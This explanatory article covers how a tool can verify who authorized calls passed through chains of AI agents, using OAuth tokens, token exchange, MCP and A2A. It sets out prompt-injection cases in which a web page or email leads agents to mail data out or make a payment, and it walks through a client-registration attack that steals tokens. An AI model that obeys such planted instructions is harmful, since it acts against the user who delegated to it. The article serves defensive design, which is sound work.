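# Verifying who authorized a tool call made through a chain of AI agents

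## How a task and its credentials pass from a person to a tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling other software. Larger tasks often pass through several agents. An orchestrator splits the task into parts and assigns them to specialist agents, which call tools, services that run searches, query databases or send mail. By the time a request reaches a tool, the person who started the task may be two or three agents away. The tool has only the request and any credentials sent with it to show whether that person authorized the call. This is a problem of access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what, and many of the methods engineers now apply to it are older than AI agents.

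Suppose Alice asks an orchestrator for research on climate policy. She allows it to search, send mail and spend up to 500 cents. The orchestrator gives the research to a specialist, which may search and spend up to 100 cents but may not send mail. The specialist then calls a search tool. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) uses the same figures in an example to explain a proposed identity protocol for agents. Alice, the orchestrator and the specialist are all principals, meaning parties whose authority a system can represent and limit. Each transfer of authority from one principal to the next is a hop, and the ordered list of principals is the delegation chain.

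### The instructions

Alice writes her request in ordinary prose, perhaps "find out where climate policy is heading and mail me a summary". The orchestrator's model reads it and writes a new message for the specialist, which might be only "research climate policy trends". This message leaves out the request for an emailed summary and any caveat that Alice added. The specialist's model turns it into a structured call containing a tool name and a query. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, describes a general hazard of long chains, which is that each hop can compress, change or lose the context of the original request.

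Between the orchestrator and the specialist, the message can travel over Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard by which agents give tasks to one another. According to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, Google and its partners launched A2A in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. A2A is organized around tasks, each with an identifier, a status and a history of messages. Agents list their skills, and the credentials they require, on a machine-readable "agent card". Version 1.0, from March 2026, requires an authorization check on every task operation but leaves the rules to whoever builds the agent. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, a post from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity services for agents, points out that no field in a request names the skill the caller wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from free text. An agent can also pause a task to ask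 for authority it lacks, and that request can pass up the chain to a person. A2A does not define what the person's answer permits, or for how long.

The specialist's call to the search tool can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP standardizes how a client, the software that connects an agent to the outside world, asks a server which tools it offers, calls one and receives the result. The A2A project recommends "MCP for tools and A2A for agents". The July 2026 release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) includes a sample call to a tool named "search". The call contains the protocol version, the tool's name, a query ("otters"), and the name and version of the client, "my-app" 1.0. These fields, with "climate policy trends" as the query, are about all the search tool would receive from the specialist's instruction.

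The sender fills in the client's name and MCP does not verify it. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) advises implementers not to rely on the name for security decisions. The July 2026 version made MCP stateless, so a server must process each request on its own and may not infer the client's identity from previous requests, even on the same connection. The call itself must therefore contain any evidence of Alice's authority, or a reference to that evidence.

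### The credentials

That evidence is usually an OAuth token. OAuth exists because people used to give applications their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. If she gave the service her password, it could do anything she can do on the site, and she could stop it only by changing the password. OAuth instead gives the service a separate, limited credential called an access token.

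Four parties take part. The user (the "resource owner" in Hardt's terms) can grant access to a resource. The client is the application that wants access, here the printing service. The authorization server checks who the user is, obtains her approval and issues the token. The resource server, here the photo site, holds the photos and accepts the token. Under MCP's rules, a protected tool server acts as the resource server, and the agent's MCP client is the OAuth client.

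An access token may be a random string that the resource server uses to look up the details, or it may contain the details itself, with a signature. The usual signed format is the JSON Web Token, or JWT, a short list of named fields ("claims") to which the issuer adds a signature. A tool that trusts the issuer can check the signature and so detect whether anyone has altered the claims. The claims in a token for Alice's specialist might look like this:

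```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "research-specialist",
  "aud": "https://search.example.com",
  "scope": "search",
  "exp": 1796428800
}
```

The first line names the authorization server that issued the token, and the second names its subject, the party whose identity the token represents. The audience ("aud") is the only service that should accept the token. The last line gives the time the token expires. The scope lists the operations the token permits, as plain strings whose meaning each service defines. Such a string can easily express "search", but it has no standard place for a limit of 100 cents or the purpose of the search.

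Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a client can use without further proof that it is entitled to them. A thief can therefore use a stolen token until it expires or the server revokes it.

Alice signs in and approves the orchestrator's request, and the authorization server issues the orchestrator one token for the mail tool and another for the search tool. To assign the research, the orchestrator contacts the specialist and presents a third token, meant for the specialist. The specialist cannot pass this token on to the search tool, because the token's audience is the specialist and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* rules require a server to reject any token that the issuer did not intend for it. The specialist therefore needs its own token for the search tool.

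The easiest way for an agent to get a token is to request it in its own name. OAuth provides the client credentials grant for clients that act on their own behalf or under an earlier arrangement with the authorization server. The search tool can rightly accept the resulting token, shown above, but it contains no reference to Alice, the orchestrator or the 100 cents.

| Step | What the instruction contains | What the credential shows |
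|---|---|---|
| Alice to orchestrator | Her request in full | Alice has signed in and approved search and mail |
| Orchestrator to specialist | A summary: "research climate policy trends" | The orchestrator may give the specialist tasks |
| Specialist to search tool | A tool name and a query | The specialist may search |

The orchestrator could instead give the specialist its own search token. The specialist could use a bearer token, but the tool would treat the specialist's calls as the orchestrator's. Token exchange is better because the authorization server exchanges one token for another and can record whom an agent is acting for.

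The audience rule prevents one service from reusing a token at another, but it also means that the token the orchestrator presented goes no further than the specialist. Prakash argues that OAuth authenticates the final hop and keeps no record of the chain behind it. That is true of the token above but too strong as a claim about OAuth in general, since the token exchange standard defines an optional field that can represent a chain of delegation.

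Authorization is optional in MCP. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic in which none of roughly 2,000 MCP servers had authentication.

Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking two graphs, one showing who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other showing where content came from and where it can flow. In Alice's case, both seem to follow the same path from her to the search tool, but they can diverge at any hop. The orchestrator can forward a request without the limits that came with it, or pass on a token without the reason for it. The graphs also diverge when the tool returns text from the web, written by people to whom Alice delegated no authority.

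### Whose name is on the call

When the search tool checks the specialist's token, it both authenticates the caller (establishes who it is) and authorizes the call (decides whether that caller may do what it asks). If the specialist tried to send mail, the mail tool might authenticate it but should still refuse the request. The specialist's own decision to call a tool does not count as authorization. Surapani and colleagues treat what a model proposes as an input to the authorization decision, which a component outside the model has to make.

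If the authorization server does put Alice's name into the specialist's token, it can do so by impersonation or by delegation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard for trading tokens, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, explains the difference. Under impersonation, the search tool cannot tell the specialist from Alice within the rights that the token covers, and its log will show Alice searching. The authorization server can still restrict the specialist to certain operations, to a few minutes or to a single use, so impersonation is safer than giving away Alice's password.

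Under delegation, the specialist keeps its own identity. The token names Alice as its subject and the specialist as the party acting for her. If an odd query turns up in the log, the tool's owner can see which agent made it, whereas an impersonation token would identify only Alice. Jones and colleagues let the authorization server decide whether to issue a token with both names, so the tool's owner cannot assume that both will be there.

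### The confused deputy

Names alone do not settle whether a call is legitimate. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the language, and the staff had given it permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save them. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

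Every check had worked as designed. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the permission attached to it, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. The staff added a system call that let a program choose between them, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's own remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have had no such capability to pass.

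An agent is in much the same position as that compiler, with a language model choosing which authority to use. Surapani and colleagues describe one such failure. A user authorizes an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for payment, which the orchestrator passes to a finance agent without the job's read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can identify the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

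Something similar could happen to Alice even though her specialist is only allowed to search. A web page in the results could contain an instruction to send the findings to an outside address. The specialist could copy that instruction into its report, and the orchestrator, which is allowed to send mail, could then follow it. Limiting the specialist's authority would not prevent this, because its report goes to an agent with more authority. A token that allowed mail only to Alice's address would block the message, but ordinary scopes such as "email.send" do not specify a recipient.

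### Five questions

For the owner of the search tool, or a reviewer who reads its logs later, the problem comes down to five questions.

1. Who is calling? In the example it is the specialist, and an ordinary access token can show this as long as the tool checks it and nobody has stolen it.
2. Who started the task? Alice did, though her name need not appear anywhere in the call.
3. Through which agents did the task pass? It went through the orchestrator and then the specialist. A token in the specialist's own name leaves the orchestrator out.
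4. Under what limits? The specialist may search and may spend 100 of Alice's 500 cents. The organizations that run the two agents may have restrictions of their own, which Alice cannot waive.
5. With what result? The search returned something and cost something, and at first only the specialist's word may vouch for either. Prakash, who asks a similar set of questions, makes it a separate one whether anybody else has verified the outcome.

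## What a valid access token tells the tool

The specialist's call reaches the search tool as a web request. The body contains the tool's name and the query, and a header contains the access token. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires clients to send the token in that header with every request and forbids putting it in the web address, which servers often copy into their logs. Before it runs the search, the tool should check the token's signature, issuer, audience, expiry and scope. MCP refers to OAuth 2.1 for the details of validation. This update of OAuth was still a draft when Surapani and colleagues surveyed the standards in August 2026.

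### The five checks

The tool verifies the signature first because, until then, the rest of the token is only text that the sender supplied. The authorization server signs each token with a private key and publishes the matching public key. NVIDIA's *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Authentication for NeMo Agent Toolkit* describes a server that verifies tokens against a published key set in this way. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly these claims, but not who sent the request, since a stolen bearer token has the same valid signature. Some systems also make the sender prove control of a key identified in the token. Surapani and colleagues note that this makes stolen tokens harder to reuse, though it cannot show that the agent is using its token for an authorized purpose.

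Anyone can generate a key pair and sign a token, so the tool also has to check that the issuer is one its owner trusts, in this case auth.example.com. An MCP server publishes the address of its authorization server, and clients must not send the MCP server tokens from any other issuer. Checking the issuer establishes who vouches for the token's claims, but their accuracy depends on how well the issuer identifies its clients.

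MCP gives an authorization server three ways to identify the client "research-specialist". An administrator can register the client in advance. The client can register itself on the spot through dynamic client registration, which the July 2026 revision deprecates. Or the client can use a web address as its identifier and publish its details, including its public keys, at that address. AGNTCY explains that a published address ties the client's identity to a domain that somebody demonstrably controls. All three methods identify a registered program, but they don't show which model was running, what prompt it had or which of several simultaneous copies made the call.

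The tool then compares the token's audience with its own address. When an MCP client requests a token, it has to name the server it wants to call so that the authorization server can write that server's address into the token. A match proves that the issuer meant the token for this tool. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, this protection against reuse at other services depends on the authorization server supporting the feature. If the token does not name the tool as its audience, the tool must confirm in some other way that it is the intended recipient, or reject the token.

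The example token expires at 00:00 UTC on 5 December 2026. Until then, the tool can confirm that the period the issuer allowed has not run out, but Alice's task may have ended hours earlier. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can also expire in the middle of a task, and that the agent may then get a new one without anyone reconsidering what it is for.

Of the five checks, only scope concerns the operation itself. The example token permits "search". If the specialist tried to delete a saved search, the tool should refuse with error 403 (an invalid or expired token produces error 401) and name the scope that the operation needs. The specialist could then ask the authorization server for a token with a wider scope. MCP recommends that agents acting for a user make this request, while agents acting in their own name may either make it or give up. If the specialist asks in its own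 name, no user is involved, so the authorization server could widen its access during Alice's task without her knowledge.

If a call passes all five checks, its access token shows that auth.example.com allows research-specialist to search this tool until midnight, but the token contains no reference to Alice.

### Three arrangements

The specialist might have arrived with less than this, or with a token that does name Alice. Suppose the search takes place at 23:41 on 4 December. Depending on the credential, the tool's log might contain one of these lines:

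```
23:41:07  search  "climate policy trends"  caller: unknown
23:41:07  search  "climate policy trends"  caller: shared key no. 7
23:41:07  search  "climate policy trends"  caller: research-specialist
23:41:07  search  "climate policy trends"  caller: alice, via orchestrator
```

The tool writes the first line if it requires no authentication. It might also record a network address and the unverified client name. The second line comes from a tool that accepts an API key, a fixed secret that works for anyone who has it. If a whole team uses the same key, the log identifies the team at best. Giving each agent its own key would help, but a key contains no information about the task and usually works until someone replaces it.

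The third line comes from the specialist's own service credential, the token examined above. This arrangement is the best for finding out who called. But if Alice's colleague Bob starts a similar task a minute later, the tool will log his search identically. Surapani and colleagues call this the "attribution gap", and they consider a call that is authenticated but untraceable to a person more dangerous than an unauthenticated one, because it looks legitimate. That seems too strong, since an unauthenticated call could come from anyone on the internet, while the third line at least leads to the company that runs the specialist. A reviewer could ask the company for its own logs and match the times. This works if the company kept honest logs and Alice's and Bob's searches did not overlap.

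To produce the fourth line, the orchestrator gives the specialist the search token it received after Alice's approval. The token names Alice as its subject and the orchestrator as the client. It passes all five checks, including the audience check, because the authorization server issued it for the search tool, but the log is wrong about who made the call. The specialist can also do everything the token permits, including deleting Alice's saved searches if she let the orchestrator do so.

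Alice's name in the token shows only that she approved the orchestrator's access to the search tool at some point. The orchestrator could use the same token for a search she never asked for.

| Question | No authentication or shared key | Specialist's own credential | Alice's token, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is calling? | Unknown, or anyone with the key | The specialist | Wrong answer: the orchestrator |
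| Who started the task? | Not shown | Not shown | Alice, if she did ask for this search |
| Through which agents did it pass? | Not shown | Only the last one | The orchestrator, but not the specialist |
| Under what limits? | None, or whatever the key permits | What the specialist may do for anyone | What Alice allowed the orchestrator |
| With what result? | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

The last row is the same throughout because the issuer writes a token before the call takes place.

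### What MCP requires

The current revision of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's software kits, so its rules affect many tools. Authorization is optional, but a server that uses it over HTTP, the ordinary web protocol, should follow the OAuth rules. A server on the user's own machine, which typically exchanges messages with the agent through the operating system, should instead take its credentials from its environment, the settings the machine gives a program when it starts.

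If Alice ran the search tool on her laptop, it might find an API key for a commercial search engine in those settings. The key would identify its owner to the search engine, which could be Alice or her employer, but not the specialist. On a laptop with one user, this may be good enough. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* observes that MCP servers generally run locally or inside a trusted network. Given those origins, it makes more sense that the protocol leaves authorization optional, but this becomes a problem when somebody puts such a server on the public internet.

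A server that uses OAuth must reject tokens meant for other services, and it must not pass on the tokens it receives. Suppose Alice's search tool gets some of its results from a paid news archive. The simplest design would be for the tool to forward whatever token it receives. The archive would then receive the same name as the search tool did, which would be Alice's if the token was hers.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for forbidding this. The archive would have to accept a token whose audience is the search tool. Someone who stole one of Alice's tokens could then get data out of the archive through the search tool. An attacker who broke into one service could use the tokens that service had received at every other service that accepted them. The archive might also treat the forwarded token as proof that the search tool had checked the request,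 when the tool had only passed it along. And the archive would log Alice or the specialist as the source of a request that came from the search tool, which would mislead anyone investigating an incident.

These reasons are convincing, because forwarding would get Alice's name to the archive but would also let every service on the way act as Alice at the others. However, the rule does not stop an orchestrator from handing over its own search token, because that token has the right audience.

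The search tool needs a separate token from the archive's authorization server, where it acts as an OAuth client. MCP does not prescribe whose name that token should contain. If the tool requests one in its own name, the archive will log "search-tool" and won't record Alice or the specialist. To get Alice's name into the log, the tool has to request a token that includes it, and the archive's authorization server needs some evidence that the tool is acting for her. Token exchange can supply this by naming the acting party in an "act" claim. Without such a mechanism, the ban on forwarding Alice's token prevents its abuse but also removes the last connection between her and the call.

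### What A2A requires

When the orchestrator contacts the specialist over A2A, the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the specialist, as the receiving agent, to authenticate every request. The sender passes its credentials in the headers, outside the A2A message, and must obtain them by a means A2A does not cover.

The credentials that an agent's card can specify include API keys, passwords, OAuth tokens and certificates. A specialist that accepts the same API key from all its callers can therefore comply with the protocol, but its log will be no more informative than the second line above. A2A leaves the agent's builder to decide what an authenticated caller may do. The specification suggests considering the skill the caller wants, the actions within the task, data policies and OAuth scopes, but requires none of these.

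A2A does require a check on every task operation, and AGNTCY explains that this check must come before any query that could reveal whether the task exists. The check prevents one of the specialist's customers from reading or cancelling another's research.

How much a reviewer can learn from a valid token about what its holder had permission to do depends on how broad the token's scopes are. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a caller can cancel a task or set up notifications about one with either of two OAuth scopes, one of which, "cloud-platform", is a general scope for Google Cloud. NVIDIA's example scope, "calculator_a2a_execute", applies to a single agent, so a reviewer would learn much more from a token with that scope.

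A2A 1.0 has no standard way to tie a credential to a task's identifier, so a token the specialist obtained for Alice's research could also work for Bob's. According to the specification, credentials that an agent requests partway through a task should go directly to the agent that needs them, because every agent in the chain could read a credential that passed through it. If the agents send one along the chain anyway, the specification recommends encrypting it and making it usable only by the agent that requested it.

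### How deployed servers authenticate

The 2025 Knostic scan that Prakash cites is weaker evidence than it sounds. Goldberg reports in *Exposing the Unseen* that Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the internet and checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools to anyone who asked. However, the search selected servers that answered an opening message without a login, so it was bound to find open ones. The researchers also didn't call any tools, for ethical reasons, and a server can list its tools publicly while refusing anonymous calls.

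A larger count from May 2026 had more mixed results. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each an MCP opening message, and identified 7,973 live servers. Two reviewers checked a random sample of 100 and found only one that was not an MCP server.

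| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

About seven in ten of these servers therefore do not use OAuth, so the five checks above do not apply to them. This is not always a failure, since most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, and fixed keys are common where a server has only one user. But one open server intended for internal use let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records. The study covers only servers that the search engines could find, so it leaves out those on private networks.

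Knostic's test stopped at the list of tools, but the security company Wiz also called tools. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that about 70% of the exposed servers in its scan listed all their tools to an anonymous caller and about 42% returned real data. One server returned a named person's retirement account balance without a login. Wiz does not give the number of servers behind these percentages. Knostic's test could overstate the danger, because some servers that list their tools do not return real data.

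According to Wiz, the open server connects to its database with the same stored credential for every caller, so an attacker's call reaches the database as an authorized, well-formed request from a known client. There is no failed login to set off an alert, and the database's log doesn't show whether the caller was an attacker or an employee.

OAuth servers also have flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them (the same number as Knostic's figure, by coincidence) and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of the servers. The sample is not representative, because the researchers chose servers that let clients register themselves and had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls, which may well be safer. Still, 81 of the 119 connected to a further service on the user's behalf, so a setup like the news archive in Alice's example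 is common.

*Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can exploit client registration to get a valid token without the user's consent. An MCP server connects users to an outside service and uses one fixed client identity there for everybody. Alice approves the connection once, and the outside service records this in a cookie in her browser. An attacker then registers a new client with the MCP server, gives a return address that he controls, and sends Alice a link. When she clicks on it, the outside service recognizes the cookie and skips the approval page. The MCP server sends an authorization code to the attacker's address, and he exchanges it for a genuine access token that gives him Alice's access, though she never approved his client. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires such servers to ask for the user's consent for each new client.

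### What documented deployments achieve

Surapani and colleagues looked for systems in which every important action by an agent can be traced to a person, stays within what that person delegated, and can be challenged afterwards. They conclude that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions from end to end. They drew on 89 sources, including many proposals and prototypes, and did not audit any production systems.

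They also rated three designs against seven requirements. The first is close to Alice's case, an MCP server with OAuth inside one organization. It does fairly well on expiry and on checking each request, but only partly meets the attribution requirement, because the token does not carry the identity of the person behind the task. The second is Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial platform where each agent runs under a role in Amazon's access system. They rate its attribution "substantial" because every call can be traced to a role. That is generous, because they define attribution as a verified chain of principals, and the person is missing here too. In the third design, agents in two organizations work over A2A with no shared identity provider or logs. It fails all seven requirements, though the reviewers assembled it from protocol documents and did not find a working example.

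The review relies on a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata for evidence of practice across organizations. In the survey, 28% of organizations said they could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. Surapani and colleagues infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this ability. But the 28% figure covers only organizations that reported it in all their environments, so the remaining 72% would include those that can trace their agents in only some.

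## Tracing a call through OAuth token exchange

With token exchange, the specialist can get a search token that names Alice. RFC 8693 (Jones et al.) defines the procedure as an additional kind of request to an authorization server, in which the client sends a token it already holds and asks for a different one. The client may be an agent, or a service that needs another token to call the next service.

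### The request and the response

| Field | Required? | What the specialist sends |
|---|---|---|
| Subject token | Yes | A token that identifies Alice, on whose behalf it is asking |
| Actor token | No | A token that identifies the specialist, which will act for her |
| Resource or audience | No | The search tool's address |
| Scope | No | "search" |

The authorization server normally authenticates the client first. The standard lets the operator decide whether to require this, but Jones and colleagues warn that without it anyone holding a stolen token could trade it for others. The server must then validate the subject token and any actor token by the rules for that type of token. It must refuse the request if either token is invalid or unacceptable under its policy. It can also decline to issue a token for the service the client wants to call. The standard does not prescribe which agents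 may act for which users.

If the server grants the request, it returns the new token and usually its lifetime. It must also state the token's scope if that differs from what the client asked for. The old token normally remains valid, and the exchange does not closely link the two. In the standard's example of delegation, the incoming token has 50 seconds left and the new one lasts an hour. The server can also return a refresh token, which the client could use to renew its access later, though Jones and colleagues expect this to be unusual.

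### Alice's task in two exchanges

Suppose the search token that the orchestrator received after Alice's approval permits it to search and to delete saved searches. The orchestrator sends this token to the authorization server as the subject token, adds an actor token that identifies itself, and asks for a token that it can present to the specialist, with the scope "search". The new token contains these claims:

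```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "research-specialist",
  "scope": "search",
  "exp": 1796428200,
  "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
}
```

The subject is Alice, and the "act" (actor) claim names the party acting for her. The orchestrator presents this token when it assigns the research. The specialist can't use it at the search tool, because the audience is wrong, so it makes a second exchange. It sends the token it has just received as the subject token, together with an actor token of its own, and asks for a token for the search tool:

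```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "https://search.example.com",
  "scope": "search",
  "exp": 1796427900,
  "act": {
    "sub": "research-specialist",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" claim names the current actor, and the most deeply nested one names the earliest. The token passes the tool's five checks, and the log can now contain a more useful line than any of the four in the previous section:

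```
23:41:07  search  "climate policy trends"  caller: research-specialist, via orchestrator, for alice
```

If Bob starts the same search a minute later, his name appears in place of hers. When tokens are random strings that the tool has to look up with the authorization server, the server can include the same "act" claim in its reply.

The chain of "act" claims does not record the limits that applied at each hop. Jones and colleagues restrict an "act" claim to information about who the actor is, and exclude fields such as expiry and audience. A reviewer can see that the orchestrator came before the specialist, but not when it passed the task on or that it limited the specialist to 100 cents.

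Counting the entries can also overstate how many parties were involved. Binula, a developer, described a case to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group that maintains the OAuth standards. One actor exchanged a token and then exchanged the result again, for instance to change the audience, so its identifier appeared twice in the nested claims, as if two different parties had acted. Binula asked whether a server should keep such duplicates or merge them, which the standard leaves open. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes letting the server leave the chain unchanged when the new actor is the same as the last one. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which has no official standing by itself.

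### Refusing calls that came through a particular agent

When a tool decides whether to allow a call, the standard permits it to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The search tool can therefore base its decision on Alice, the scope and the specialist. It can log the orchestrator's name, but the name must not affect the decision.

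Suppose the orchestrator flooded the search tool with junk queries last month, and the tool's owner wants to block it. The tool can refuse the orchestrator's direct calls, because the orchestrator is then the current actor. If the orchestrator calls through the specialist, its name is nested one level below the current actor, and the tool must not use it as a reason to refuse the call. The owner could block the specialist instead, but that would also block the specialist's other customers.

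The operator of the authorization server may be able to help. In the second exchange, the server reads a token that still lists the orchestrator as the current actor, so on a literal reading of the rule, the server may refuse the exchange because of the orchestrator. The request also names the search tool, so the server can apply a policy specific to that tool. But this check reaches only one hop back. If the specialist had passed the research to a third agent, the orchestrator would already be an earlier actor when that agent asked for a search token.

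Operators can also agree on rules that go beyond the standard. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), another Internet-Draft, defines a claim that declares which of six profiles a token follows. If a token declares a profile, its listed chain becomes authoritative, and a tool can use the chain in access decisions as long as the profile discloses enough of the path. For example, a profile that shows only the current actor doesn't let a tool block the orchestrator. If the token declares no profile, earlier actors remain informational.

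A blocklist would still miss some agents. If the orchestrator hands its own search token to another agent, that agent takes no part in an exchange, so its name never enters the chain.

### Naming an actor in advance

The authorization server needs some basis for deciding that the orchestrator may act for Alice. It might have a record of her consent or a general policy. Her token can also contain a "may_act" claim, which names a party allowed to act for her:

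```
"sub": "alice",
"may_act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
```

During the first exchange, the server can compare this name with the actor token, or with the client's own identity if there is no actor token. If a different agent presents Alice's token, the mismatch gives the server grounds to refuse.

The claim is optional, and the standard does not require servers to enforce it. Like "act", it identifies a party but sets no conditions, so Alice could not use it to let the orchestrator act for her only until midnight or only with the search tool. Those limits have to come from the rest of the token.

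A "may_act" claim also covers only one step. The subject token in the second exchange is the one the orchestrator obtained, so it would need its own "may_act" claim naming the specialist. McGuinness would make this explicit by forbidding servers to copy the claim into the tokens they issue, and would let a server rely on the claim only if it trusts the token's issuer to make such statements about Alice. McGuinness's draft wrongly describes the standard's "may_act" as having no field for the issuer that assigned the actor's name. Jones and colleagues allow one and note that it is sometimes necessary. Without it, a server might confuse two companies' agents that are both called "orchestrator".

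### Tokens that name no actor

The authorization server may omit the "act" claim even if the client sends an actor token. If the request contains no actor token, Jones and colleagues treat the result as impersonation. In their example, a client sends a user's token and receives one with the same subject and scope but no actor.

The standard's main worked example resembles the news archive case from the previous section. A front-end service receives a user's token and, without sending an actor token, exchanges it for one that is valid for one minute at a back-end service. The new token names the user and the back-end service but not the front-end service that requested it. If Alice's search tool got its archive token this way, it would comply with MCP's ban on forwarding tokens. The archive would log a search by Alice, but the log would not mention the search tool, the specialist or the orchestrator.

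A tool therefore cannot take a missing "act" claim to mean that the user made the call directly. Many deployments infer the actor from the client identifier, which a token can contain in a separate claim. McGuinness points out that this fails if several agents share one registration, the request passes through intermediaries, or the token crosses into another organization. In Binula's tokens, the client changes between the exchanges while the actor stays the same, so the two identifiers can vary independently.

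The owner of the search tool could reject any token without an "act" claim. The standard allows this, but the rule would also block Alice when she uses the tool herself, unless the tool had another way to recognize her. McGuinness would instead require the authorization server to include the claim in every token that represents delegation. If a client asked for a delegated token that the server could not issue, the server would have to refuse the request instead of returning a token without an actor.

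### Two descriptions of the standard

Nested "act" claims can record the original authorization chain in a token issued by exchange. Prakash writes that delegation by token exchange produces a new token with no record of that chain, which is wrong in general but right about the impersonation example, the front-end service, and any server whose operator has chosen not to record actors. Prakash also objects, correctly, that only the authorization server can narrow a token's scope. The orchestrator cannot remove a permission from a signed token without invalidating the signature, so it has to request a narrower token from the server.

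*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a proposal for limiting what chains of agents can do, describes the standard more accurately. According to the paper, nested "act" claims record who acted and "may_act" restricts who may act, but the standard does not define how authority should narrow at each hop. However, the standard does not require servers to record the chain of actors, though it allows them to.

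A token exchange can narrow authority, but the standard doesn't require it to. In Alice's case, the first exchange removed the permission to delete saved searches because the orchestrator asked only for "search". Jones and colleagues mention narrower tokens for downstream services as one use of token exchange, and suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes as protection against abuse. But they don't require the new scope to fit within the old one, and in both examples in their appendix, the scope comes back unchanged. If the orchestrator had asked for both permissions, the server could have granted both. Even granting a wider scope than Alice approved would not in itself have broken the standard.

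The *OAuth Actor Profile* draft forbids a wider scope when the client exchanges one signed access token for another. It attributes this limit to a section of RFC 8693 that defines the scope claim but doesn't require the limit. A developer who trusted this citation could wrongly conclude that every server that follows RFC 8693 already narrows authority.

### Whether the listed chain took place

Chiradeep Chhaya (2026) told the OAuth working group on 27 February that the token exchange standard does not require a server to check that the subject token and the actor token belong to the same delegation. A valid signature on the new token therefore does not prove that the delegation chain listed in the token took place.

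Chhaya argued that errors in the history matter even though tools are not allowed to use earlier actors in access decisions, because organizations increasingly rely on the history for audits and compliance reports, to detect unusual behaviour, and to establish whether a person was involved. Among other measures, Chhaya suggested making a check like "may_act" mandatory, but acknowledged that the claim confirms only who the actor is, not that the actor's credential came from the same delegation.

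Ayesha Dissanayaka, who was working on a draft about agents that act for users, agreed that there was a gap but objected to specifying the whole chain in advance. Agents often find one another during a task, so Alice's first token would have to list every agent that might become involved. Dissanayaka's group was considering a check each time an agent tried to bring in another. The server would apply its policy or, if the risk was high, notify the user and ask for approval.

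The group was also considering a rule that the subject token's audience must match the party named in the actor token. Alice's second exchange would pass because the specialist submits a token meant for itself, but the first would fail because the orchestrator submits one meant for the search tool. The server would have to give the orchestrator a separate token intended for exchange.

Chhaya supported both measures, together with "may_act", but listed several drawbacks. Each hop would need another round trip to the authorization server, and an outage there would stop all delegation between agents. Matching names is also difficult because a large service may run dozens of copies of an agent, each with its own identifier, behind a single public name.

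On 12 March, Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services replied that the standard's security section needed more guidance but perhaps no new requirements. Lombardo regarded each exchange as a risk decision for the authorization server, because the server cannot determine in advance which agents will take part in a task and may accept or refuse an exchange for many other reasons. Lombardo thought a standard way to record the chain was needed but belonged in a separate document. It should be optional for servers, Lombardo argued, because a record that helps auditors also discloses past interactions to whoever receives the token. Lombardo also rejected Chhaya's precedent, a 2025 vulnerability in a Microsoft identity service, because it had a different cause.

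Chhaya conceded the point about the precedent and agreed that the harder cases depend on the deployment, but argued that operators can weigh a risk only if they know about it. Chhaya knew of no mainstream authorization server that checks the integrity of delegation chains, and said this was because nobody had told developers to look, not because they had judged the risk acceptable. Chhaya now asked only that the specification name the threats and recommend a check in the few cases where the right default is clear.

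Chhaya offered no survey to support the claim about mainstream servers, but the argument for written guidance is still strong because the people who bear the risk often don't decide how to handle it. The authorization server's operator chooses which checks to make, while the search tool's owner, who may work for another company, reads the resulting chain in a log. The token does not show which checks the server made, so the tool's owner has to ask the operator.

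### Guidance since the debate

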